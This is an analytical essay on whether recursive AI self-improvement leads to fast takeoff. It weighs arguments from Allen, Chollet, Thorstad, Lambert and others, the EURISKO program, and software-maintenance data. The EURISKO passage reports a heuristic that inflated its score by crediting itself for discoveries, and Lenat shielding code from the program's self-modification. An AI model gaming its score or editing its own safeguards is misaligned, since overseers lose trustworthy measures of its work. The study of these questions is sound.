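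This also weakens the claim that there is no single place to improve intelligence. A change that makes training more efficient can improve a model's programming, translation and arithmetic at once. Hanson could still be right about how people find such changes, because a good training recipe contains many small decisions. An AI that gets better at making them one by one may advance steadily, without a sudden jump.

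### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that a singularity was not near. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected technological progress to keep accelerating. Their main idea was the "complexity brake". They wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because a closer look keeps revealing more variation (reprinted in The Dish, *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

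AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen's argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely by 2045. His "complexity brake" applies to brain science, and he thought it applied to AI research too.

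Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen's partial answer was that even a good scan is not enough if you don't know how the scanned parts behave. Deep learning has since avoided much of this dispute, because developers have trained very capable models without a detailed understanding of the brain and with only a limited understanding of the models themselves. Slow progress in understanding therefore doesn't always slow improvements in performance.

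The idea is also hard to carry over from brains to AI. As researchers studied the brain, the list of things they knew they had to explain grew, but the brain was no more complicated than before. An AI system may itself become more complicated as people improve it, which would make it harder to change. Or it may become simpler, like AlphaGo Zero. AI Impacts concludes that Allen's argument is too qualitative to settle the matter, because we can't tell from slow progress and a long way to go whether AI will arrive by a particular date.

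### Bottlenecks in the parts left unimproved

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. One of his reasons was that when part of a system improves itself, the other parts "inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". Tuning an AI's brain without changing its environment, he wrote, is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. He also thought that smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating, and that science advances at a roughly linear pace even though scientists' tools keep improving.

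In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding similarly argues that if AI programmers suddenly made the number of agents working on better software a million times larger, the supply of hardware and energy would soon hold them back. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on Intel, which uses computers to design the chips for faster computers. Intel has had this feedback loop for decades, but its percentage growth has slowed as it has got bigger.

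In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky says that smart agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them. The world economy, for example, did not stop growing in 1200 for lack of wheat. It has grown roughly exponentially, and he argues that this refutes Chollet's claim that real systems can't grow that way.

Yudkowsky is right about that, but the example doesn't show that takeoff would be fast, because the world economy takes about fifteen years to double by Hanson's figure.

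Yudkowsky makes a better argument in the same reply, about AI researchers. Chollet had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast, with ordinary computers and no new physical experiments. He guesses that AI progress might speed up by a factor of 50, even with bottlenecks using up 95% of the extra speed. Modern AI research may depend more heavily on computing power than he assumed. But his example does show that Chollet would have to prove both that a bottleneck exists and that it is tight enough to prevent rapid progress.

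Yudkowsky answers the point about coordination with a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who discussed their moves on an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. He argues that people combine their thinking badly because speech is slow and every child has to learn everything again, while copies of an AI could share what they know much more directly. Yudkowsky accepts that recent scientific progress looks roughly linear. He blames human institutions for that and doesn't expect a single unified AI to have the same trouble, but he gives little evidence for either claim.

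### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doesn't dispute that AI may reach roughly human-level intelligence. He disputes the growth that is supposed to follow, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are. He gives five reasons for doubt:

1. **The burden of proof.** A growth claim this strong needs correspondingly strong evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Growth curves of this kind have misled people before. In 1960 a well-known model of world population predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.
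2. **Good ideas become harder to find.** Research is like fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s it produced less than one.
3. **Bottlenecks.** One slow step can hold up the whole process, however fast the other steps become.
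4. **Physical constraints.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
5. **Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs.** In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

His second reason, the most important one here, concerns the scarcity of ideas rather than the complexity of systems. He accepts that human researchers struggle partly because there is so much to learn, and that AIs would handle this better. But the fishing problem, in which the easiest ideas are found first, is "a feature of problems, not agents", so even a more capable researcher would have fewer easy ideas left to find.

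This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI researchers would escape diminishing returns altogether. It is less decisive against acceleration, as one of his own examples shows. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, while the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold. Spread over about 21 doublings, that fall means each doubling took roughly 14% more research effort than the one before. In the toy example's terms, *g* was about 1.14. If each doubling had also raised the supply of research effort by more than 14%, the doublings would have come faster and faster, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

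Thorstad warns that even a small rate of diminishing returns has a large effect over many cycles. That is true, but the gains compound as well. Over the same period, the research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of 18, while the number of transistors grew by a factor of about three million. We don't know how much research effort each improvement in AI adds, or whether ideas for improving AI are getting harder to find as slowly as ideas for chips or as quickly as ideas for drugs.

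The evidence for Thorstad's fifth reason depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess and Go, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one, whether the players are beginners or masters. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad is still right that more computing power doesn't automatically bring proportionately more intelligence. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. But his sceptical conclusion, like the optimistic one, requires an agreed unit of intelligence.

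Thorstad also adds to the criticism of Chalmers's Turing example that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. If so, the example shows the effect of a difference in design ability, but not that design ability rises with intelligence. Thorstad accepts that some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance describe real improvements, such as training an AI on a whole national library, but he sees no reason to think that these would be large or lasting enough for an intelligence explosion.

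*Rebooting the Singularity*, which combines philosophy with empirical evidence, defends the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical critics such as Thorstad. But it defines the hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI can contribute to AI research. This is much weaker than the version Thorstad attacks, since it doesn't require growth to continue over many orders of magnitude. Thorstad himself says that weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration, so both sides could be right about the version they chose.

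*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) supports him on the most extreme version, in which growth becomes infinite at a fixed date. This is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so there are many possibilities between Bostrom's model and steady progress.

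### How quickly difficulty has to rise

Naam tried to calculate when rising difficulty would prevent a runaway. His model, quoted in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, assumes that a designer of intelligence 1 can create a system of intelligence 2. If difficulty rises with the square of the system's intelligence, a system of intelligence 2 is four times as hard to design as one of intelligence 1. Naam concluded that in almost any case where difficulty rises faster than the system's intelligence, intelligence converges instead of running away.

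But the result depends heavily on whether each generation starts from scratch. Suppose the first designer does 4 units of work per round, which is just enough to create a system of intelligence 2, and that work per round rises in proportion to intelligence. If every new system must pay its full design cost, growth stalls below 4. If it can reuse all the earlier design work and pay only for the difference, growth continues at close to 2 points a round:

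| Round | Intelligence, designing from scratch | Intelligence, reusing earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 8.6 |

If difficulty rises with the power 1.5 instead of 2, systems that start from scratch still stall, now below 8, but systems that reuse earlier work improve faster every round. If difficulty rises with the cube, systems that reuse earlier work don't hit a ceiling, but their progress keeps slowing down. Real AI development lies between the two columns, since most of the recipe carries over but the weights usually don't.

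Gwern's main objection is that Naam holds resources fixed. An AI that could obtain thousands of times as much computing power would not be limited to what its intelligence alone could achieve. Gwern also doubts that the worst case is a good guide to difficulty. Finding the shortest route through a huge number of cities may be hopeless, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Similarly, an AI designer would need only a better successor, not the best possible one.

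## The case that refinement runs out and new designs are needed

Tomasik, Hanson and Thorstad all doubt that improvement stays easy. But somebody could accept that refinement stays easy, and that AI will be very good at it, and still argue that it isn't enough. On this view, a design eventually has little left to refine, and progress then depends on how quickly somebody finds a new one. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a recent version of this case in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026).

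### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert thinks AI is already making large models much easier to build, and he expects at least a year of rapid progress, but he doubts that this progress will compound. That would require models to keep improving models in a closed loop, with each round bringing bigger gains than the last and no loss of efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so he calls the process "lossy self-improvement".

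Part of the friction is that AI can automate too narrow a range of research. AI agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. But users don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, Lambert says over 90% of the challenge is in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He says the best researchers make many ideas work together.

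Improving many abilities together is harder than improving one. Suppose a developer cares about twenty abilities, and a change that improves one of them has a 10% chance of damaging each of the others. The chance that it damages none of the other nineteen is about 13.5%, so only about one improvement in seven is safe to keep. This slows refinement but doesn't stop it, because an agent that can test all twenty abilities can discard the harmful changes. The problem is worse if nobody can measure an ability quickly. Lambert worries most about the ability to design experiments and build better models, which may not improve just because a model gets better at other things.

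He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel, and illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If *n* workers can share a fraction *p* of a job, and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job gets faster by a factor of

*1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)*

When *p* is 90%, ten agents make the job about 5 times as fast, a hundred make it about 9 times as fast, and ten thousand make it just under 10 times as fast. Lambert thinks that in AI research, the part that can't be shared is the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could come up with 300 or 400 tasks a day. Similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions.

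The limit in Amdahl's law assumes that the sequential part stays as slow as before. If better models halved the time that part takes, the limit in this example would rise from 10 to 20. Lambert expects AI models to have the same trouble when they manage other agents, but he gives little reason to think they would reach their limit as early as people do.

The remaining friction is political, because people decide which projects get computing power. Lambert thinks this will continue however good the models become. He thinks a company is unlikely to give AI models billions of dollars' worth of computing power to run experiments from start to finish. He says this friction is minor on its own.

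These frictions slow refinement, but Lambert argues from the recent history of language models that it also runs out. Developers moved to much larger models in 2023. By 2025 they had added inference-time scaling, which lets a model spend more computation on each answer, and in 2026 they are using AI to refine the whole development process. Each wave feels exponential near its start, and he expects this one to flatten too. He thinks AI will take over much of the engineering and then basic model research, making the industry "supercharged at hill climbing", or very good at finding the next small improvement. But he sees no simple path from there to the next paradigm, such as models that keep learning after their training ends.

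He therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, with a few years of lossy self-improvement and no fast takeoff. He says AI could still become capable of replacing most remote workers during those years.

This forecast rests on a short record. People found the earlier paradigms, but until recently no AI was capable enough to join the search, so the record is weak evidence about whether AI could find the next one. A reader of the essay also objected that better models will create useful training data for themselves, beginning with mathematics. That may well work where a computer can check the answers, but how it would help with research that nobody can score quickly is less clear.

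### The bootstrap fallacy

People suspected that self-improving programs eventually stop improving long before language models existed. Hall wrote in 2007 that many AI researchers considered it a fallacy to expect a machine to improve itself without limit, and that they called this the "bootstrap fallacy".

The hope of creating an intelligent program by teaching a simpler one goes back to Turing. In 1950 he estimated that sixty programmers might write an intelligent program directly in fifty years, or 3,000 person-years. He suggested instead writing a program like a child's mind and teaching it. Hall puts the teaching at less than 1% of the effort of direct programming, but this leaves out the work of writing the child program, which Turing only hoped would be easy.

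For decades researchers tried and failed to write programs that learn as people do. According to Hall, the programs they built were of two kinds. Some learned from experience, but only within an area that their designers had chosen. Others were more general, but "learned" only when somebody programmed them. There is a theoretical reason to expect this. A learner needs some bias about which patterns to look for, or it has too many possibilities to consider. A stronger bias makes learning faster, but also less general and more likely to get stuck.

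Hall himself doesn't accept the dictum. Evolution also searches for improvements and builds on what it finds, and every new structure increases the number of possible next changes. By the dictum's logic, evolution should have stopped improving life at the single-celled stage. It didn't, so there must be some way to keep a search manageable as complexity grows. A single scientist may get stuck with the wrong bias, but a community can try many. He concludes that the failed programs were below the level at which open-ended improvement begins.

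Language models have since crossed the divide that Hall described, because they learn from examples across a huge range of subjects. This weakens the old evidence considerably but doesn't refute the dictum, since learning from what people have written is different from improving oneself without limit.

### EURISKO

Two programs by Douglas Lenat came closest to the kind of learning that the dictum's supporters thought impossible. The earlier one, AM, explored mathematics. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding new ones. By modifying and combining concepts, AM arrived at arithmetic and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries it began to produce junk, such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less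 than 10%.

Lenat had written AM's heuristics for sets, and they worked poorly in number theory. When he added some new ones by hand, the share of good concepts rose slightly. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's limit to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

Lenat therefore built EURISKO, which could modify its heuristics in the same way as any other concept. It could also change its "slots", the categories in which it described concepts, and parts of its own code. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), reported very different results for different parts of the program:

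| What EURISKO changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Heuristics | Several useful new ones, along with many bad ones |
| Slots | New types appeared rarely, but Lenat thought them among its most important long-term work |
| Pieces of its own code | Mostly useless changes or bugs, with occasional improvements |
| The control code that decided what to do next | Always bugs |

EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of up to about 100 spaceships. Lenat started it with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the design, simulated battles and turned the lessons into new heuristics. After about 10,000 battles it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and this fleet won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won again with a fleet of mostly very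 fast, unarmoured ships.

Lenat went through EURISKO's results each morning, weeding out bad heuristics and rewarding good ones, and gave himself 60% of the credit for the win. The game also suited the method. *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a forum post, suggests that the win is better evidence about Traveller than about EURISKO, because fleet design largely decided each battle and a computer could simulate many battles. Lenat wrote that EURISKO had mostly found loopholes in the rules.

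In chip design, EURISKO found a simple device that computes two logical functions at once. In mathematics, it found about 200 interesting concepts in 500 hours, including 11 useful heuristics, but no powerful new ones specific to set theory or number theory. One heuristic reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, an early example of how misleading a single score can be when a program is free to optimise it. EURISKO's rules could have altered any ordinary safeguard against this, so Lenat had to put a small part of the code beyond their reach.

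Lenat attributed the difficulty to language. He had written AM in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, so small changes to its code often produced sensible mathematical ideas. The same kinds of changes to heuristics almost always produced useless rules. EURISKO worked better because Lenat had developed a new language in which a small change to a heuristic usually meant something. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) also concluded from Lenat's work that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of its concepts and their meaning. A program that keeps extending its own vocabulary has to preserve this match through each generation. So although EURISKO did much of the refining, Lenat did most of the redesign that made the refining productive.

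Yudkowsky once wrote that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. It could modify even the rules that modified its rules, but only blindly or by simple procedures. He thinks it stalled because it lacked insight, by which he means the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. A critic replied that all insights run out in the same way, whether people or programs have them. If Yudkowsky is right, a more intelligent system might not have stalled at all, whereas the critic would expect it to stall too, but later.

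EURISKO was far too limited to settle that, but it does show that a system can have access to its own rules and code without being able to use them well. Lenat also noted that a program that experiments in a simulator can't get beyond the knowledge built into the simulator. Given a simulation of Newton's physics, it might discover Newton's laws but not Einstein's. AI systems that do AI research have an advantage here, because a training run is a real experiment and can produce results that nobody expected.

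### A new paradigm as the start of a fast takeoff

Even if progress depends on a new design, takeoff could still be fast. One AI safety researcher agrees that language models will never become superintelligent, but expects their successor to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years, and possibly in a single training run.

The researcher takes the human cortex to be a fairly uniform learning system. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, and with that one design people have invented farming, science and computers. The researcher concludes that there should be a fairly simple and very powerful learning method that nobody has found yet. Language models mostly copy people, which may limit them to what people already know, but a system that learned more like a brain would have to work things out for itself. It would do little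 of interest until nearly all its parts were in place, and any obstacle that could keep it from becoming superintelligent would have stopped it before that point. The researcher guesses that the remaining work to reach superintelligence would then take between zero and 30 person-years of research. By the researcher's account, *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, puts the same work at millions of person-years.

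In Bostrom's formula, this takeoff comes from low recalcitrance. It would be fast even if research effort did not increase, and recursive self-improvement would only shorten it further. This is about the strongest possible version of the premise in comparison B, because creating the new system takes decades and improving it takes almost no work.

Other researchers replied that a new paradigm would pass through intermediate levels too. Developers would have a weaker version before the complete one, and could combine it with language models or train it partly on human examples. The new paradigm would probably work first with a huge amount of computing power and become efficient only gradually. A simple idea can also take a long time to develop. Thirty pages might be enough to explain the core of modern language models, but developing them took years of research. One of these researchers expects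 a takeoff of six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

Another objection appeals to evolution. Natural selection builds on changes that help straight away, so each part of the brain's learning method was probably useful when it was added. If there are twenty parts, say, a system with twelve should already be useful. The reply is that few people will take a new kind of AI seriously, even if it is useful, until it can do things that language models can't, and that might require nearly all twenty parts.

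This reply explains why a takeoff might be surprising, but not why it would be fast. Suppose a new design starts at zero and gains 10 points a year while language models stay at 80. Hardly anybody pays attention to it for eight years, and then it overtakes the language models. It still needs another eight years to reach 160, unless the later points are easier to gain than the earlier ones.

The researcher thinks they will be easier, and compares the new design to AlphaZero, which needed much more work to reach the level of a skilled human than to go far beyond it. But one critic estimates that even this second step would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. A 300-fold increase would be a serious obstacle if the new design already fills a data centre, but easy to provide if it can learn on a single gaming graphics card, as the researcher expects. The objection about intermediate levels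 is therefore strongest if the first working version needs a lot of computing power, which seems likely, since developers usually get a method to work before they make it efficient.

### When refinements add up to a new design

The difference between a refinement and a new design may only be one of degree, since many refinements can add up to a new design. Both Lambert and the researcher who expects a sudden takeoff assume that we can tell them apart. EURISKO, for example, developed its first winning fleet by adding ships, making them smaller and thickening their armour, and it kept the changes that won. None of these steps was much of a new design, but the final fleet had so little in common with the usual ones that experienced players jeered at it. Engineers also developed the modern steam engine step by step from cruder machines. Lambert himself expects AI to progress from optimising code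 to choosing architectures, which already makes refinement and new design harder to tell apart.

However, refinements accumulate only if each step is worth keeping. Suppose the current design scores 100, and a rival design could eventually score 200 but scores 60 at first. A search that accepts only immediate gains will never switch to the rival. People can sometimes make the switch despite the initial drop, as Chalmers argued.

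Programs can also sometimes move to a new design when refinement stalls. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, EURISKO treated the cycle as a sign that it was stuck and tried a very different design. It also made use of accidents, as when a lifeboat in one simulated battle survived round after round because nothing could hit it, and EURISKO made a ship of that kind part of its strategy.

So where we draw the line between refinement and new design may not matter much. How often small gains add up to a much better system matters more, as does the time and money it takes to jump to a new design when they don't. Jumps were quick in Traveller, where a simulated battle took 2 to 30 minutes, but they are slow and expensive in AI research if each attempt needs a large training run.

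### What would tell the views apart

One way to test whether refinement runs out would be to keep computing power fixed and leave the research to AI systems for several years, without any new principles from people. If refinement runs out, the gains on a broad range of unfamiliar tasks should shrink, and recover only when people contribute a new method. If refinements add up, the gains should continue, and the AI systems should end up using methods that their developers had never tried. The judges would have to decide in advance what counts as a new method, or each side could relabel the results to suit itself. Rapid progress over the next year or two won't settle the question, because Lambert expects it too, and neither will high scores on a single measure.

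Researchers could run a quicker test by training an AI only on material from before a major advance, giving it the training recipe and computing budget of the time, and seeing whether it finds the advance. Success would be strong evidence against Lambert's view, while failure would be weaker evidence for it, because an AI trained only on older material might be less capable than current ones.

We need different evidence to judge how fast a new paradigm would take off. If a new kind of AI is useful alongside language models for years without surpassing people, the critics of the sudden-takeoff view are right. If that doesn't happen, we may not learn that they were wrong until the takeoff is nearly over.

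## What software projects show about changing code and starting again

Tests like these would take years. But programmers have chosen between changing a system and starting again since at least the 1960s, and some recorded how much work it took. Their records are fairly direct evidence on whether changing a system takes less work than starting again, though they all come from people working on ordinary software.

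### Why old code gets harder to change

A program that nobody changes will run the same way for as long as its machine lasts, so it isn't obvious why an old program should be harder to improve than a new one.

The computer scientist Meir Lehman spent much of his career on this question. In *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (1996), Lehman recounts how a 1968 study of programming led to an investigation of how OS/360, an operating system for IBM's large computers, had changed. This work produced eight "laws of software evolution" over twenty years. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013), a review of research on the laws, reprints the 1974 version. According to the first law, people keep changing a system that is in use until replacing it with a new or restructured one becomes more economical than changing it further. According to the second, a system's entropy, or roughly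 its disorder, increases with time unless people work to keep it down.

*Laws of Software Evolution*, an online summary, quotes Lehman's 1996 wording of the second law, in which a program's complexity increases "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". This condition makes the law more plausible but harder to test, because if a program stays simple for twenty years, we can always say that somebody must have done the work. The law also doesn't specify how much work is needed. Another of the laws holds that the rate of work on a program stays roughly constant over its life. If that's right, upkeep takes up a growing share of the work, and improvement slows down even when people have plenty of ideas. But this law describes organisations whose programmers don't get faster when their program improves, whereas an AI working on its own code might get faster as the code improves.

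In *Software Aging* (1994), Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering, gave two reasons why programs decline. One is that users' expectations change. The first product he built, in 1960, would still have done its job perfectly if he could have found a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would have wanted it, because users had come to expect instant responses and menus. The other is what he called "ignorant surgery", in which people who don't understand a program's original design make changes that conflict with it. Programmers then have to know both the original rules and the exceptions. Eventually even the original designers no longer understand the program, and the people who changed it never did. Each further change then takes longer and is more likely to introduce a bug.

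Only the second cause makes code harder to edit. The first means the owners have more editing to do, and a program written from scratch today will need the same kind of editing in ten years.

Robin Hanson, who thinks AI progress depends on getting many details right, generalizes the idea. In *Why Does Software Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, he proposes that systems which adapt to one context become more fragile and harder to adapt to the next. He sees this in brains, species, cells and product designs as well as in software. Elsewhere on the blog, he contrasts such systems with cars and buildings, which can be kept in nearly original condition by replacing worn parts. The changes a firm or program undergoes as it adapts are rarely separate parts that can be replaced later. Hanson still held this view in 2025, when he explained in the interview *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* why he thinks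 large codebases inevitably rot.

Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, disagreed that code becomes inflexible as it ages. He thinks software fails when people stop updating it, and he cites Apache and Linux as examples of software that improved through updates. The name of the web server Apache is a pun on how heavily its programmers had patched it. Linus Torvalds wrote the first Linux kernel for one type of personal computer, and after decades of changes it runs much of the internet and provides the basis for Android phones. If old code became inflexible, Lemire argues, every startup would have to write its own database and web server. He thinks programmers want to start again partly because writing code is more fun than reading it.

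Hanson replied that systems like these grow old and large *because* their core architecture doesn't change. He distinguishes architecture from content, the part people can add to or change without changing the rest. The more content a system has, the harder it becomes to change its architecture. When a new environment needs a different architecture, people mostly have to start over.

This reply is close to circular, because if architecture is defined as whatever you can't change on its own, it can hardly fail to be the difficult part. Evidence could show how often a new use needs a new architecture, and Linux went from a desktop computer to phones, apparently without one. Hanson's evidence on the other side is that people start from scratch far too often for youthful arrogance to explain it. But they may do that because the new program has a different job, or because the old one belongs to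 a competitor. Lemire picked programs that survived, which leaves out web servers that became too rigid to patch.

### How much of maintenance is improvement

Software maintenance includes more than repair. Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins sent a questionnaire about maintenance work to 120 organisations and analysed the 69 replies in *Characteristics of application software maintenance* (1978). The managers who replied attributed 60.3% of maintenance effort to "perfective" work, 18.2% to adapting programs to changes around them, and only 17.4% to fixing faults.

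It is tempting to conclude that 60% of maintenance is enhancement, but "perfective" also covers better documentation and more efficient code. Lientz and Swanson followed up with a survey of 487 organisations, and DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance* takes a finer breakdown from the book they published in 1980:

| Maintenance work | Share of effort |
|---|---|
| Enhancements for users | 41.8% |
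| Changes to data inputs and files | 17.4% |
| Emergency fixes | 12.4% |
| Routine debugging | 9.3% |
| Changes to hardware and system software | 6.2% |
| Better documentation | 5.5% |
| More efficient code | 4.0% |
| Other | 3.4% |

Maintenance took half of the staff's time on average, so these organisations spent about a fifth of all their programming time giving existing programs features that users wanted.

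All of these numbers are managers' estimates. In the survey of 69 organisations, about half of the managers said they had based their answer on this point on reasonably accurate data, and 8.7% said they had no data. Schach, Jin and colleagues (2003), in *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories*, doubted that even the first group's data were accurate. They classified each change between successive versions of a commercial real-time program, the Linux kernel and the compiler collection GCC, and found that corrections made up 53 to 57% of the total, over three times the share in the 1978 survey.

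The two results don't measure quite the same thing. Schach and colleagues counted change-log entries, so fixing one line of a comment counts as much as rewriting a module. They argue that measuring effort would widen the gap, because another study found that a correction takes about 1.8 times as much effort as a perfective change of similar size. But an operating system and a compiler also differ from the business programs of the 1970s, whose users kept asking for new reports and features. I would not give a single number for the true share of enhancement, because it probably varies a great deal with the kind of software.

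Even at the low end, organisations were improving old programs all the time, which suggests that they found it cheaper than replacing them, though not necessarily easy. *Problems in application software maintenance* (1981), which uses the survey of 487 organisations, reports that trouble with product quality and programmers' effectiveness was worse for older and larger systems. Lehman and Parnas would expect this, but the survey compared different systems at one moment, so the older ones may have been worse from the start.

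### The price of changing half a program

The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives a formula for comparing the work of editing code with the work of starting again. COCOMO II estimates how much work a software project will take, and its developers fitted its main constants to 161 real projects. When a project adapts existing code, the model counts each old line as a fraction of a new one.

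The first step is to measure the size of the change:

*AAF = 0.4 × DM + 0.3 × CM + 0.3 × IM*

DM is the percentage of the design that has to change, and CM is the percentage of the code that has to change. IM is the work of integrating and testing the adapted software, as a percentage of the work normally needed for software of that size. If all three are 50, AAF is 50, and "changing half" refers to that case here.

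Three ratings then adjust the price. AA, from 0 to 8, covers the work of deciding whether the old code is suitable. SU runs from 10 for clear, modular, well-documented code to 50 for obscure spaghetti code. UNFM runs from 0 for a programmer who works with the code every day to 1 for one who has never seen it. The cost per line, relative to writing the line new, is

*[AA + AAF × (1 + 0.02 × SU × UNFM)] / 100* if AAF is 50 or less, and

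*[AA + AAF + SU × UNFM] / 100* if AAF is more than 50.

If a team changes half of a clear program that it knows thoroughly and doesn't need to assess, AA and UNFM are both 0, so the change takes 50/100, or 0.5, of the effort of writing the program new. If the team has never seen the program and every rating is the worst possible, AA is 8, SU is 50 and UNFM is 1. The same change then takes (8 + 50 × 2)/100, or 1.08, which is 8% more effort than writing the program new.

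The middle column below uses AA of 4, SU of 30 and UNFM of 0.4:

| Size of change (AAF) | Clear, familiar code | Middling code | Worst ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| 75 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.58 |

With the worst ratings, rewriting becomes cheaper once AAF passes 46. With middling ones, it takes 84. (The manual puts the worst case at twice the cost of new code, but the formula gets there only if integration takes far more work than it would for new software.)

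These figures are in lines of code, and effort rises slightly faster than the number of lines. In the manual's example, an average project of 100,000 new lines takes 587 person-months. If each line counted as 0.5 new lines, the same program would take about 264 person-months, and at 1.08 it would take about 641.

The formula multiplies SU by UNFM, so it adds no penalty for terrible structure when programmers know a program completely. Much of the effort of working with old code therefore goes into finding out how it works, and the manual cites an estimate that understanding the software takes 47% of maintenance effort. This fits Parnas's account of ignorant surgery. But he also describes programs that nobody understands any more, and the owners of such a program can't hire anyone who already knows it completely. The GAO, the US government's auditor, warned in 1981 that understanding and modifying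 a poorly documented program might be more trouble than building a new one.

Another hidden cost is checking that the changed parts still work with everything else. If a program has *m* modules, all connected to each other, and a programmer changes *k* of them, the number of connections to check is

*k × (m − k) + k × (k − 1)/2*

Ten modules have 45 connections if each is connected to all the others. Changing two modules means checking 17 connections, or 38%, and changing five means checking 35, or 78%. The first few modules changed therefore add the most checking per module. Good structure greatly reduces the checking, because in a modular program most modules aren't connected to most others.

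### The NASA modules behind the formula

The formula's nonlinear shape is based on records from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory. The manual cites a 1988 analysis by Richard Selby, which found that reusing a module cost about 5% as much as developing it from scratch, even if nobody changed a line, and that small modifications were disproportionately expensive.

The manual describes the data as "nearly three thousand reused modules", which seems to be a mistake. In *Enabling reuse-based software development of large-scale systems*, Selby (2005) analysed 2,954 modules, including newly written ones, from 25 systems in what looks like the same collection. On average, only 32% of each project was reused or modified software. He sorted the modules into four classes: new, reused unchanged, reused with less than 25% revision, and reused with more. The unchanged modules had the fewest faults.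 The heavily revised ones took the most effort to correct, even more than new modules.

Thomas, Delis and Basili (1997), in *An Analysis of Errors in a Reuse-Oriented Development Environment*, used the same four classes on seven later NASA projects, all of them simulators in the programming language Ada:

| Origin of component | Errors per 1,000 statements | Errors that took over a day to correct | Rework, in staff-hours per 1,000 statements |
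|---|---|---|---|
| New | 13.0 | 10.1% | 118 |
| Over 25% changed | 14.0 | 17.7% | 157 |
| Under 25% changed | 7.4 | 13.1% | 77 |
| Unchanged | 1.2 | 22.4% | 15 |

Light editing cut errors by almost half, while heavy editing brought no advantage over new code. The extra rework on heavily changed components was not statistically significant. Thomas and colleagues think adapting a component is hard partly because the programmer has to keep in mind both what it does now and what it should do, while somebody writing a new one only has to think about what it should do.

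This probably does not mean that a programmer who needs to change more than a quarter of a component should throw it away. The rework figures leave out the effort of writing the component, and heavy editing may still save a lot of that. The components also were not assigned to the four classes at random. The heavily changed ones were larger than the new ones and depended on about twice as many other units, so they may have been the hardest parts of each system and might have needed a lot of rework even if written from scratch.

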